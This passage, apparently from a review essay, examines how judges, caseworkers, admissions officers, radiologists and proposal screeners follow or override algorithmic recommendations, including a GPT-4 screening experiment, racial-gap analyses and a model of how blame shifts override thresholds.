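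A worker who thinks this way can believe the prediction and still override it, so a more accurate model would not prevent such overrides. Workers also have practical goals. One supervisor screened out a case with a score of 13, which carried no clear recommendation, partly to spare caseworkers the investigation. Another worker estimated that always following the tool would require at least 50 per cent more caseworkers.

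Judges have aims besides preventing crime, such as deterrence and retribution, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention and which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure. Admissions officers must consider the make-up of the whole class. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work at the same university in which removing race from the ranking models made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. An officer who wanted a diverse class would have a reason to depart from such a ranking, even if it predicted admission well.

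### Doubt about the tool

One supervisor ran the same case several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. After an experience like that, a worker may distrust every score, even when the tool has all the relevant facts. A screener said that using the tool without knowing what went into it was like religious faith.

All four supervisors and some screeners said they still used the score when they were unsure what to do, and one reported following it more when in a hurry. But many found middling scores, from 10 to 14, useless.

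Some judges also know little about the risk assessments they use. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which 29 per cent of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with theirs, and 22 per cent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

The problem is more acute for radiologists because they can examine the same image as the software. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and determine bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first reading without explanation. In one department, the radiologists regularly questioned such results, comparing them with their own reading, and took them into account in their final judgments.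 In the other two, the radiologists did neither.

An expert can override a recommendation without having judged that it was wrong. For example, a radiologist who never uses the software's results will override every result that conflicts with their own first reading, including the correct ones.

### Fear of a grave error

Experts may agree that a harm is unlikely and still refuse to risk it. One Allegheny caseworker reviewed a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool rated the case low risk, which by default meant no investigation. The caseworker said they would override it because the allegation was serious and similar to an earlier one.

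Whether such an override makes sense depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that missing a case of abuse does 19 times as much harm as a needless investigation. If the probability of abuse is 5 per cent, the expected harm of not investigating (0.05 × 19 = 0.95) equals that of investigating (0.95 × 1 = 0.95), so the worker should investigate whenever the probability is higher. Workers who think missed abuse is worse than the county's cut-offs imply will override low scores even if they accept that the scores are accurate. However, an investigation can also traumatise a family.

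The medicine case also shows that the kinds of reason can overlap. The caseworker knew details of the allegation that the model lacked, but also feared the consequences of ignoring the allegation, and may not have known which reason mattered more to the decision.

### How workers' decisions changed the racial gap

If county records overstate the risk in families that use public services, and Black families use those services more, following the score should lead to more investigations of Black families than workers would choose on their own. Cheng and colleagues tested this with county data from August 2016 to May 2018. They kept only reports in which workers had a choice, which left 51,750 entries, each for one child in one report.

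They compared the workers' actual decisions with a simulated policy that investigates every case scoring 15 or more and no others. The simulated policy would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers screened in 61.8 per cent of Black children and 52.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

In April 2022 the county sent the researchers corrected data, which identified individual children and families with open cases more reliably. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

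| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone: Black and white children screened in | 71.0% and 51.0% (gap 20.0) | 67.9% and 50.0% (gap 17.9) |
| Workers with the score | 61.8% and 52.8% (gap 9.0) | 50.2% and 43.1% (gap 7.1) |
| Workers before the tool, from January 2015 | 52.5% and 41.2% (gap 11.3) | 50.5% and 42.7% (gap 7.8) |
| Accurate decisions: score alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
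| Accurate decisions: workers with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main result held after the correction. It also holds for other cut-offs, although a cut-off of 15 produces the second-largest gap of any from 10 to 20. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool's "high risk" band starts there and because it gives an overall investigation rate close to the real one.

But the simulation is less suited to counting overrides. Because of a software fault, workers saw some wrong scores until December 2017. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores, which is the right choice for judging what an automated policy would have done. As a result, some workers counted as disagreeing with the score may have followed the one they saw on their screen.

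In the original figures, the gap narrowed because workers' overrides lowered the screen-in rate for Black children by about 9 percentage points and raised it for white children by about 2. Workers screened out 22.3 per cent of all Black children against the score and screened in 13.1 per cent against it. For white children, the figures were 17.6 and about 19.5 per cent. (The paper's text gives 29.5 for the last figure, but its table of decisions implies 19.5.)

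These percentages are shares of all children, and the score flagged more Black children to begin with, so they don't show that workers were readier to override the score in favour of Black families. Among flagged children, workers screened out 31 per cent of the Black children and 35 per cent of the white ones. Among unflagged children, they screened in 45 per cent of the Black children and 40 per cent of the white ones. So workers given the same recommendation were, if anything, slightly more likely to investigate a Black family. Differences in risk may explain part of this, since 52 per cent of the flagged Black children had scores in the mandatory range, compared with 44 per cent of the flagged white children.

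The gap narrowed because workers overrode the score often, in both directions and for both groups. Frequent overriding brings two groups' rates closer even if the overrides have nothing to do with race. Tossing a coin for each child, for example, would have removed the gap entirely. The figures therefore fit one supervisor's statement that the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". They are only weak evidence that workers spotted and corrected racial bias in particular scores.

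The corrected data also suggest that workers mostly decided as they had before, since their gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 after. By contrast, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. One proposed explanation is that the score prompted workers to compare a low-scoring Black child with other low-scoring children.

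The accuracy figures in the table can't show whether the workers or the score made better decisions. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. But investigating a child makes foster care more likely, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it. The comparison also reversed when the data changed, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the claim that the score was more accurate than the workers. Both papers add that workers were not trying to predict these outcomes.

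### What judges' departures reveal

Economists often infer reasons from decisions instead of asking people for them. For overrides, the usual method is to measure how far each decision departs from the recommendation, and then to run a regression, which estimates how the departure varies with each recorded fact about the case while holding the others constant. For sentencing it might look like this:

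actual sentence − recommended sentence = a + b₁(young) + b₂(employed) + b₃(married) + b₄(Black) + error

Because the left-hand side is a difference, each coefficient is a fact's weight in the judges' sentences minus its weight in the recommendations. Suppose that, all else equal, being young adds 10 months to the recommended sentence but only 4 months to the actual one. Then b₁ is −6. These judges are lenient towards young defendants compared with the recommendation, but they still sentence them more harshly than similar older defendants.

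An analysis of judges' decisions needs to include all the relevant facts together, because the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of another. For example, if youth itself raises a risk score, younger defendants can reach the same score with shorter criminal records. Among 100 younger and 100 older defendants for whom the recommendation is jail, the younger group might contain 80 first offenders and 20 repeat offenders, and the older group the reverse. If judges jail half of all first offenders and 90 per cent of repeat offenders, whatever their age, they will jail 58 of the younger group and 82 of the older one. The judges would seem to favour youth when they are favouring short records, and a regression that included criminal records would show no leniency towards the young.

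In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a risk score along with a sentencing recommendation. The score influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But the working paper version also reports that judges systematically showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, and connects this to a long-standing practice of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

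This leniency was relative to the score, and young defendants still fared worse than before. The Washington Informer, describing the study's data from 2000 to 2004, reports that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison after Virginia adopted the score in 2002. Their sentences were 12 per cent longer than those of older defendants. Judges seem to have partly adopted the harsher treatment of the young that the score implied.

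Risk scores often include employment, so a coefficient on it shows whether judges give a job more or less weight than the formula does. The same is true of marital status when a score includes it. Race is usually not an input, so a coefficient on race means either that judges treat Black and white defendants differently when their recorded facts are the same, or that the data lack some relevant fact that varies with race.

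The Informer also reports longer jail sentences for Black defendants after the change in Virginia, but judges' overrides may not be the cause. Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, so a score that penalises youth can lengthen their sentences even if every judge follows it. The Kentucky bail reform gives clearer evidence about overrides. According to Lee and colleagues, judges there overrode the recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

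In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac interpret the Virginia judges' departures as suggesting that the judges had other objectives. The most natural candidate is mercy towards the young, and the long tradition of leniency towards young offenders favours this explanation. But the regression only identifies the facts that go with an override, and judges who underestimated how often young people reoffend would produce the same coefficient.

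### Can stated reasons be trusted?

Reasons that experts write down after a decision deserve the least trust, particularly when a superior will read them. In Allegheny County, supervisors who override a mandatory score have to explain why, and workers knew that an analytics team tracked how often overrides happened. Supervisors therefore have an incentive to write something the county will accept.

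Written explanations also leave out the cases in which workers disagreed and gave way. Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgment, so that nobody would accuse them of not using the tool. The form itself may have discouraged overrides, since workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used their answers. (A later section takes up blame, and also lending decisions that suggest bias behind some overrides.)

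People can also be honest but mistaken about what influences them. One screener said that the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers watched that screener switch from "screen out" to "screen in" after seeing a high score that was still below the level that makes an investigation mandatory. The researchers observed only 21 decisions that involved the tool, so this case can't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show that experts' claims never to rely on the tool can't be taken at face value.

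Another weakness of the interviews about the racial gap is that workers in 2021 were explaining decisions made from 2016 to 2018 with an earlier version of the tool, after the researchers had shown them the statistics. Four caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race. Five caseworkers said they considered it, to allow for bias in who gets reported. Both groups may have been telling the truth, but the decision records don't show which workers behaved as they described.

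Experts' decisions can vary with their experience, which they are unlikely to give as a reason for following or overriding an algorithm. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that senior workers were far more likely to screen in a report, even after allowing for the risk score and other features of the case. Less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived.

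Regressions can't replace interviews, however, because they can use only recorded facts. In a regression, the decision to investigate because of the visiting relative would look like an unexplained or even arbitrary departure. Interviews can suggest which facts to record, and researchers can test some of the reasons workers give. If workers discount old convictions, for example, they should override high scores more often when an old conviction raised the score. To check a claim about a visiting relative, researchers would need the screener to record the visit when taking the call, before seeing the score.

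## Do experts treat favourable and unfavourable verdicts differently?

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode both high and low scores, but most studies give a single override rate, which doesn't show whether experts override favourable or unfavourable recommendations more often. The direction matters because the two kinds of override risk different errors. In admissions, for example, a screener who overrides only "admit" recommendations will turn away some people who deserved a place, while one who overrides only "reject" recommendations will let some weak candidates through.

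In one field experiment, advice from the language model GPT-4 strongly influenced people screening proposals, mostly by making them reject more of them. In another, university admissions officers seem to have made much the same decisions whether they saw a higher or a lower score.

### GPT-4 at a competition for health projects

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for social entrepreneurs. Its staff filter out about half of the entries before outside judges see the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this first stage. They drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 entries to a 2024 competition on access to health care, and 228 people screened them between April and June of that year.

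Of the 228 participants, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or other affiliates, whom the study counts as experts. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit.

A proposal had to meet all five criteria to avoid rejection. MIT Solve's screeners regard three of them as objective: the project has at least a prototype, it addresses the competition's question, and it depends on technology. They regard the other two as subjective: the application is complete and intelligible, and it is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

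The researchers gave GPT-4 a separate prompt for each criterion, with one passing and one failing example from the previous year. The model generated some reasoning and then a probability that the proposal met the criterion. A proposal needed at least 75 per cent on all five criteria to get a "pass", and only 20 of the 48 did. The screening was deliberately strict, because the organisers wanted to remove more than half of the entries, and the researchers instructed the model to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion.

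Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, GPT-4's "pass" or "fail" on each criterion, or the same verdicts with written reasons of around 200 words. Under all three, screeners could open an AI-generated summary of the proposal, so even the "human-only" condition included some AI help. A clock counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners passed 68 per cent of proposals without recommendations, 62 per cent with them, and 57 per cent when they also had reasons.

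### Was "fail" more persuasive than "pass"?

The next table separates favourable and unfavourable verdicts. Its first column of figures shows how often screeners who saw no recommendation made the same decision as GPT-4.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement, no advice shown | Agreement, recommendation only | Agreement, recommendation and reasons | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
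| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% | 47% and 47% |
| Fail (all) | 38% | 60% | 65% | 35% and 44% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% | 56% and 48% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% | 27% and 42% |

In percentage points, "fail" had about twice the effect of "pass". It raised agreement by 22 points, or 27 with reasons, compared with 10 for "pass". *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that screeners aligned with the AI "especially when rejecting ideas".

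But screeners already agreed with most of the "pass" recommendations before seeing them, so the advice could change few of those decisions. The last column allows for this by showing the share of disagreement that the advice removed. Without advice, screeners failed 22 per cent of the proposals that GPT-4 would have passed. With advice they failed about 10 points fewer, a 47 per cent reduction in disagreement. For "fail" recommendations, the reduction was 35 per cent, or 44 per cent when the advice came with reasons. By this measure, which reflects reliance better than the agreement rate does, screeners were no more willing to follow "fail" advice than "pass" advice. But the shares are imprecise, and the gap between them could be due to chance.

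Much of the overall fall in the pass rate was also due to the model's strictness. In the group without advice, GPT-4 and the screener disagreed in 46 per cent of cases, and in four-fifths of those the screener passed a proposal that GPT-4 had failed. Advice from such a strict model was almost bound to lower the pass rate. A fair test of whether people prefer negative advice would need a second model that was too lenient by a similar amount, which the experiment didn't have.

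The best evidence for a real asymmetry comes from the 72 experts. "Pass" recommendations with reasons raised their pass rate by 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but raised the non-experts' by about 16. "Fail" recommendations on subjective criteria, with reasons, lowered the experts' pass rate by 27 points. The experts already agreed with GPT-4 more often on the proposals it passed, by roughly 9 points, so they had less room to move, but that probably isn't enough to explain so small an effect. However, this is one of many comparisons in the paper, and a "pass" without reasons raised the experts' pass rate by 7 points. Lane and colleagues stress that the overall effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

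### What the written reasons changed

When GPT-4 failed a proposal on subjective criteria, adding reasons raised agreement by a further 11 or 12 points, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). Reasons made no difference to agreement with "pass" and had no detectable effect on agreement with failures on objective criteria.

So the reasons had the most influence where screeners had the least to check them against. Screeners could check the application to see whether a prototype existed, but whether a proposal deserved a reviewer's time was a matter of opinion. Most screeners who received no advice thought that these proposals did deserve it.

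The timing data suggest how this might have happened. Screeners who had several paragraphs of extra text to read took no longer over their decisions than the other two groups. Unless they skipped the reasons, they must have spent less time on the application itself. (A later section compares other experiments on explanations.)

The researchers also logged mouse clicks for 1,959 of the decisions, as a rough measure of how closely screeners engaged with a proposal. They report that when GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they were also shown its reasons. Their regression supports a weaker claim, that more clicks went with a lower pass rate in all three groups, but the fall was smaller among screeners who had advice. With 2.7 times as many clicks, the pass rate was 39 percentage points lower among screeners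 without advice, 22 points lower among those with recommendations and 11 points lower among those who also had reasons. These figures treat the coefficients as changes in the chance of passing, because the table is labelled as a linear probability model, but the researchers interpret them as log odds in the text.

In all three groups, people who clicked more were more likely to reject these proposals, which meant agreeing with GPT-4. But the model had less influence on heavy clickers than on light ones. When proposals failed on subjective criteria, it had more influence on heavy clickers, though this was clear only when screeners saw no reasons.

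Clicks are poor evidence of careful thought. Screeners who rejected a proposal had to select the criterion it had failed, so rejecting could itself add clicks. Screeners were also not randomly assigned to click more, and a person may click more because they already doubt the recommendation.

### Did the advice cause wrongful rejections?

Judging whether screeners wrongly rejected a proposal requires a standard for the right decision. Every version of this study uses the opinions of other people who read the proposals, rather than the projects' later success, and the versions reach different conclusions.

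Lane and colleagues first issued the paper in August 2024. In that version, MIT Solve judges each rated six of the proposals on four scales. The researchers then compared the average ratings of proposals that screeners passed with the ratings of those they failed. A larger gap means the screeners' decisions matched the judges' views more closely.

| Judges' scale | Gap, no advice | Gap, recommendation only | Gap, recommendation and reasons |
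|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice helped on these figures, and the differences between them are small. But the paper's text says that screeners given only recommendations outperformed those who also had reasons. In the 2025 version, which fits the table better, Lane and colleagues report that both AI groups beat the human-only group and that reasons brought no further gain. They add that reasons may have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. These results rest on only 48 proposals, so they could change if a handful were judged differently.

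A 2026 version reports worse effects from giving reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations improved decisions "whereas narrative explanations do not". Reasons made screeners follow wrong recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives" (wrongful rejections). They also reduced corrective overrides, which the researchers call productive overrides. The consultancy Okoone reports in its summary, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, that the benchmark was now the judgment of four human experts and that reasons also reduced wrongful approvals. Neither account gives the size of these effects.

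The screeners' decisions were the same in every version, so the new benchmark may explain much of why the verdict on reasons changed. Suppose that reasons turn 5 decisions in every 100 from "pass" to "fail". If the panel wanted 3 of those 5 proposals to advance, reasons add 3 wrongful rejections and remove 2 wrongful approvals, which lowers accuracy by one point. If the panel wanted only 2 of them to advance, accuracy rises by one point. A slightly stricter panel could therefore reverse the finding on accuracy. It would be less likely to alter the finding that reasons made people reject more, because that comparison doesn't depend on a benchmark.

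Both 2026 accounts call the 228 screeners "experienced evaluators", which is wrong for about two-thirds of them. Okoone also reports that evaluators accepted the model's recommendations 67 per cent of the time. In the 2024 paper, that figure is the average agreement with the model across all three groups, including screeners who saw no recommendation and so could not have accepted one.

### A higher score for the same applicant

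The admissions experiment described at the start asked a narrower question: does the same applicant do better if the officer happens to see a more favourable score? Lee and colleagues call the answer *algorithmic sensitivity*:

algorithmic sensitivity = admission rate when officers see the higher score − admission rate when they see the lower score

They calculate it only for applicants whom their two models scored differently. When the first model gave the higher score, officers admitted 4.48 per cent of applicants whose higher score was displayed and 4.20 per cent of those whose lower score was displayed. When the second model gave the higher score, the rates were 4.27 and 3.71 per cent. Averaging the two differences gives the estimate of 0.42 percentage points reported earlier.

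The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points. An effect at the top of that range would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The study makes a large effect unlikely, but the score may still have had some influence.

Bigger differences between the two scores did not have bigger effects, as they should have if officers relied on the score. Among applicants whose scores differed by three steps, showing the higher score appeared to lower the chance of admission by 3.7 percentage points when it came from the first model, and to raise it by 1.0 point when it came from the second. Across the almost 4,000 applicants whose scores differed by three to six steps, the average effect was about 0.05 points, with a standard error of roughly half a point.

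A low base rate could also hide an effect, because officers can't do much to reduce a 4 per cent chance. The researchers therefore looked separately at 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or a 10 from at least one model, and who got in far more often. The effect was again close to zero. (The text puts it at −0.5 points, whereas the groups in the accompanying table average about +0.3.)

These results can't show directly whether officers treat good and bad scores differently, because every officer saw some score. But if low scores hurt applicants and high scores did nothing for them, applicants would still have done better when officers saw the higher score, and the estimate would have been clearly positive. It wasn't, so the officers can't have been responding strongly to either kind of score, at least over the range of differences between the two models' scores.

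Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for their result, which the experiment can't distinguish. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but ignored modest differences, seeing applicants scored 6 and 7 as much the same. If the second explanation is right, a score of 2 instead of 9 might have mattered a great deal, but hardly any applicants received scores that far apart.

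### Why the two experiments differ

The experts among the MIT Solve screeners also rejected many more proposals when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Expertise therefore may not explain the difference between the two groups, even though the admissions officers were professionals and most of the MIT Solve screeners were students.

The lack of a right answer in admissions is not a sufficient explanation either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyse data with an AI coding agent and make a policy recommendation. As in the admissions experiment, the researchers randomised advice on questions without a right answer. At four technical choices in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. Participants, who did not know this, chose the agent's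 option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. That is a large effect, but the effect on the final recommendation was only 17 percentage points, which could be chance.

A more likely explanation is that GPT-4 and the coding agent each proposed a decision, while the decile score did not. The university told officers to treat the score as a rough signal of which files to read early or look at twice. Most of the disagreements between the models were also in the middle of the scale, where neither score amounts to a "yes" or a "no".

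The experiments also made different comparisons. Lane and colleagues compared advice with no advice, while Lee and colleagues compared advice from two models. Suppose that every score, high or low, led admissions officers to read strong files first, which gave those applicants a better chance. Lee and colleagues would miss most of that effect, because both models put roughly the same people near the top.

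Finally, the officers could read recommendation letters and counsellors' reports that the models lacked. The MIT Solve screeners worked from the same application as GPT-4 and had two and a half minutes for it. People with private information have a better reason to disregard a model's score. Neither experiment varied the form of the advice, the time available or the amount of private information separately, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

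### Settings with the opposite pattern, or none

Drug alerts are the clearest case of experts rejecting unfavourable verdicts. An alert warns that a prescription may be unsafe, and the prescribers in Alabama overrode nearly all of theirs. They must have left most other orders unchanged when the software raised no alert, so a hospital would find far more overrides of "unsafe" verdicts than of "safe" ones. The sentencing judges in Virginia also departed from unfavourable verdicts when the defendant was young.

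*If you give a judge a risk score* (Albright, 2019) shows that, under Kentucky's bail reform, judges replaced a recommended default with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the work, the judges' discretion widened racial gaps in detention before trial.

A judge who imposes harsher conditions than the default is rejecting a comparatively favourable verdict. Judges in Kentucky did this more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar cases. An overall override rate for lenient recommendations would hide this difference. But the difference doesn't show that judges in general overrode lenient recommendations more readily than severe ones.

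The admissions experiment provides a partial comparison. Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 1.6 percentage points for applicants from under-represented minorities and by 0.25 points for everyone else. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, nor is the difference between them.

In Allegheny County, the answer depends on which data one uses. In the original figures, workers investigated 40 per cent of the white children whom the score did not flag and declined to investigate 35 per cent of those it did, so they seemed slightly more ready to override low scores. In the corrected data, the score flagged half of the white children and workers investigated 43.1 per cent of white children overall, which implies that workers overrode high scores about 14 percentage points more often than low ones. For Black children, the corrected totals also point towards more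 overriding of high scores, though less conclusively. The county's records therefore give little support to either view.

Breast screening is a useful case because the same program can give both favourable and unfavourable verdicts. The German PRAIM study (2025) examined mammography software that marks some scans as normal and raises alerts on others. A radiologist overrides a "normal" by sending the scan for further examination, and overrides an alert by clearing the scan.

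Comparing the two override rates would be misleading, for much the same reason as at MIT Solve. The great majority of women screened have no cancer, so a radiologist who ignored the software would still agree with nearly every "normal". If alerts appear only after the radiologist has judged a scan clear, every alert marks a disagreement, as with drug alerts. A high override rate for alerts and a low one for normals would then not be evidence of how the radiologist treats good or bad news. To measure that, researchers would need to know what radiologists would have decided about the same scans without the software.

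### Flaws that someone can check

Unfavourable verdicts may be influential because they tend to be more specific. Even the MIT Solve screeners who saw no written reasons could see which criterion GPT-4 had marked as failed, so they could check whether the prototype or the technology, for example, was missing. A "pass" gave them no single thing to check, because it meant only that GPT-4 had found nothing wrong.

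Similarly, one earlier paper can prove that a research idea is not new, but no number of papers can prove that it is new. *Scideator* (Radensky, Siangliulue and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model classifies a research idea as "novel" or "not novel" and lists the closest existing papers. In a study of the tool, 22 computer scientists tended to lower their own rating of an idea's novelty after a verdict of "not novel", which they could check against the listed papers. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because participants may have lowered their ratings without reading any of the papers.

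The MIT Solve results are a better test of whether people follow unfavourable verdicts because they can check them. If so, objective failures should persuade people more than subjective ones. The results matched this prediction when the advice came without written reasons. It removed 56 per cent of the disagreement over objective failures and 27 per cent over subjective ones.

Ease of verification does not explain the effect of adding reasons. Reasons raised the figure for subjective failures to 42 per cent, close to the 48 per cent for objective ones, although they made matters of opinion no easier to verify. An explanation of what is wrong with a proposal seems able to take the place of checking it. The 2026 version of the study, as quoted by Wright, likewise describes the reasons as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

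Checking should also protect against bad advice, because someone who looks for a supposedly missing prototype and finds it will override the recommendation. If screeners had been verifying the flaws that GPT-4 named, most of the resulting rejections would have been justified, and the reported rise in wrongful rejections would be hard to explain. Checkability could therefore plausibly explain why people accept a correct "fail", but not why they accept a mistaken one.

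Experts sometimes reject an algorithm's warning even when it identifies a specific flaw, as doctors do with drug allergy alerts. An alert names the drug and the recorded allergy, and the doctor can check both in seconds. Doctors override it anyway, often because the patient has already taken the drug without apparent harm. That history is also easy to check, whereas an MIT Solve screener had no such history to consult.

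### Errors that nobody discovers

The other explanation is that mistaken acceptances are easier to notice than mistaken rejections. If an MIT Solve screener passes a weak proposal, an outside judge reads it and may wonder why it passed, but no judge ever sees a strong proposal that the screener rejected. Similarly, a university can see an admitted student struggle but seldom learns how a rejected one fared elsewhere. A screener who wants to avoid visible mistakes should therefore be more willing to follow a recommendation to reject than a recommendation to accept.

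This explanation predicts different overrides in different settings, which makes it easier to test. In bail decisions, the visible mistake is to release someone who then commits a crime, because nobody finds out that a detention was needless. Judges would therefore be more willing to override lenient recommendations than harsh ones. The Kentucky overrides did go in the harsher direction, but the explanation doesn't account for why they fell more heavily on Black defendants. In child welfare, the visible mistake is to ignore a child who later comes to harm, so workers would override low scores more than high ones. The original Allegheny figures fit that prediction, but the corrected figures contradict it.

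Doctors can see the harm from both kinds of mistake. A patient who goes without a needed painkiller will complain, and a patient who reacts badly to a drug will return. But most overridden alerts lead to no harm that anyone notices, so overriding them seems to have been right. That experience could lead doctors to dismiss alerts regardless of how they view negative verdicts in general.

Fear of visible mistakes doesn't explain the MIT Solve experiment well. Screeners driven by that fear should have been harsh when working alone, but they passed 68 per cent of the proposals. In interviews, they said that people tend to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when it has no clear defect. Most of them were students who would never meet the judges and had nothing to lose by passing a weak entry. Professional screeners with reputations to protect might behave differently (the next section covers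 blame and pay).

Okoone reports that the researchers offer a related explanation based on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal also preserves the status quo and commits no money, so it is easier to justify when the facts are uncertain. GPT-4's reasons would then supply a ready-made justification for the cautious choice. This would explain why reasons increased agreement with "fail" but not with "pass". But this explanation predicts an effect for every kind of failure, and the study detected no effect of reasons on objective criteria.

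An organisation could test the visibility explanation by sending a random sample of rejected proposals to its judges and telling screeners that it does so. If screeners follow "fail" because nobody discovers wrongful rejections, they should override it more often once they know that judges might see the proposals they reject. The sample would also partly solve the problem of selective labels, because the organisation would learn how good its rejected proposals were.

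## How do blame, liability and pay affect overriding?

An expert who overrides an algorithm and turns out to be wrong may have to justify the decision to a supervisor, a court or a newspaper. As a simple model shows, that prospect can change what the expert decides even if their opinion of the case stays the same.

Suppose an evaluator has to approve or reject a case and believes, after seeing any recommendation, that the case is good with probability *p*. Let *A* be what a wrongful approval costs the evaluator and *R* what a wrongful rejection costs. Approving is a mistake only if the case is bad, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *A*. The expected cost of rejecting is *p* × *R*. Approving is therefore the cheaper choice when

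*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) derives the same rule for a manager making a hiring decision. If hiring a bad candidate and rejecting a good one carry equal penalties, the manager hires anyone who is more likely to be good than bad.

Now suppose that an evaluator who wrongly approves a case against a "reject" recommendation faces an extra penalty of 1 for ignoring a warning. Wrongly rejecting a case against an "approve" recommendation adds a penalty of only 0.1, because people seldom discover such errors. These numbers are hypothetical.

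| Recommendation | Cost of a wrongful approval | Cost of a wrongful rejection | Approve if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Reject" | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Approve" | 1 | 1.1 | 0.48 |

An evaluator who is 60 per cent sure that a case is good would approve it without a recommendation but reject it if the algorithm said "reject". Blame attached to the "approve" recommendation changes the decision only when the evaluator is between 48 and 50 per cent sure that the case is good. This kind of blame could be one reason the experts at MIT Solve responded more to "fail" than to "pass".

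### Recommendation-dependent preferences

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) builds a theory on this idea. In it, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. Overriding the recommendation brings the decision-maker a personal penalty, on top of the harm done, only if the override proves wrong.

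They give two reasons why people might be reluctant to override a recommendation. The first is institutional, since an override may trigger an audit, or a public backlash if the released defendant commits a crime. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point, a mistake made by departing from it hurts more than the same mistake made by following it. Loss aversion could affect even someone who answers to nobody.

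A recommendation therefore changes both *p* and the threshold. The information it carries improves decisions by changing *p*, but the change in the threshold makes them worse, because the expert sets aside private information that would have justified an override.

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example in which the expert and the algorithm each see a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The case is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends rejection when its own number is above 0.5, and the expert sees the recommendation but not the number. If both kinds of mistake cost 1, the averages for 1,000 cases are:

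| | Wrong decisions | Overrides of "reject" | Corrective overrides of "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 250 | – | – |
| Expert with recommendation, no blame | 125 | 125 | 94 |
| Expert with recommendation, blame of 1 for wrongly overriding "reject" | 132 | 83 | 69 |

The recommendation halves the number of wrong decisions, but blame adds back about 7 of them. The share of overrides that correct an error still rises from 75 to 83 per cent, because blame deters the doubtful overrides first. An institution that judged its experts by how often their overrides proved right would therefore conclude that blame had improved their decisions, when it had made them slightly worse.

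Blame does little damage here. Even if the expert feared it so much that they never overrode a "reject" without being certain, they would make about 188 wrong decisions, fewer than the 250 they make alone. However, McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some other settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. The risk is greatest in hard cases, where the expert is likely to be wrong whatever they do and agreeing with the algorithm becomes their main concern.

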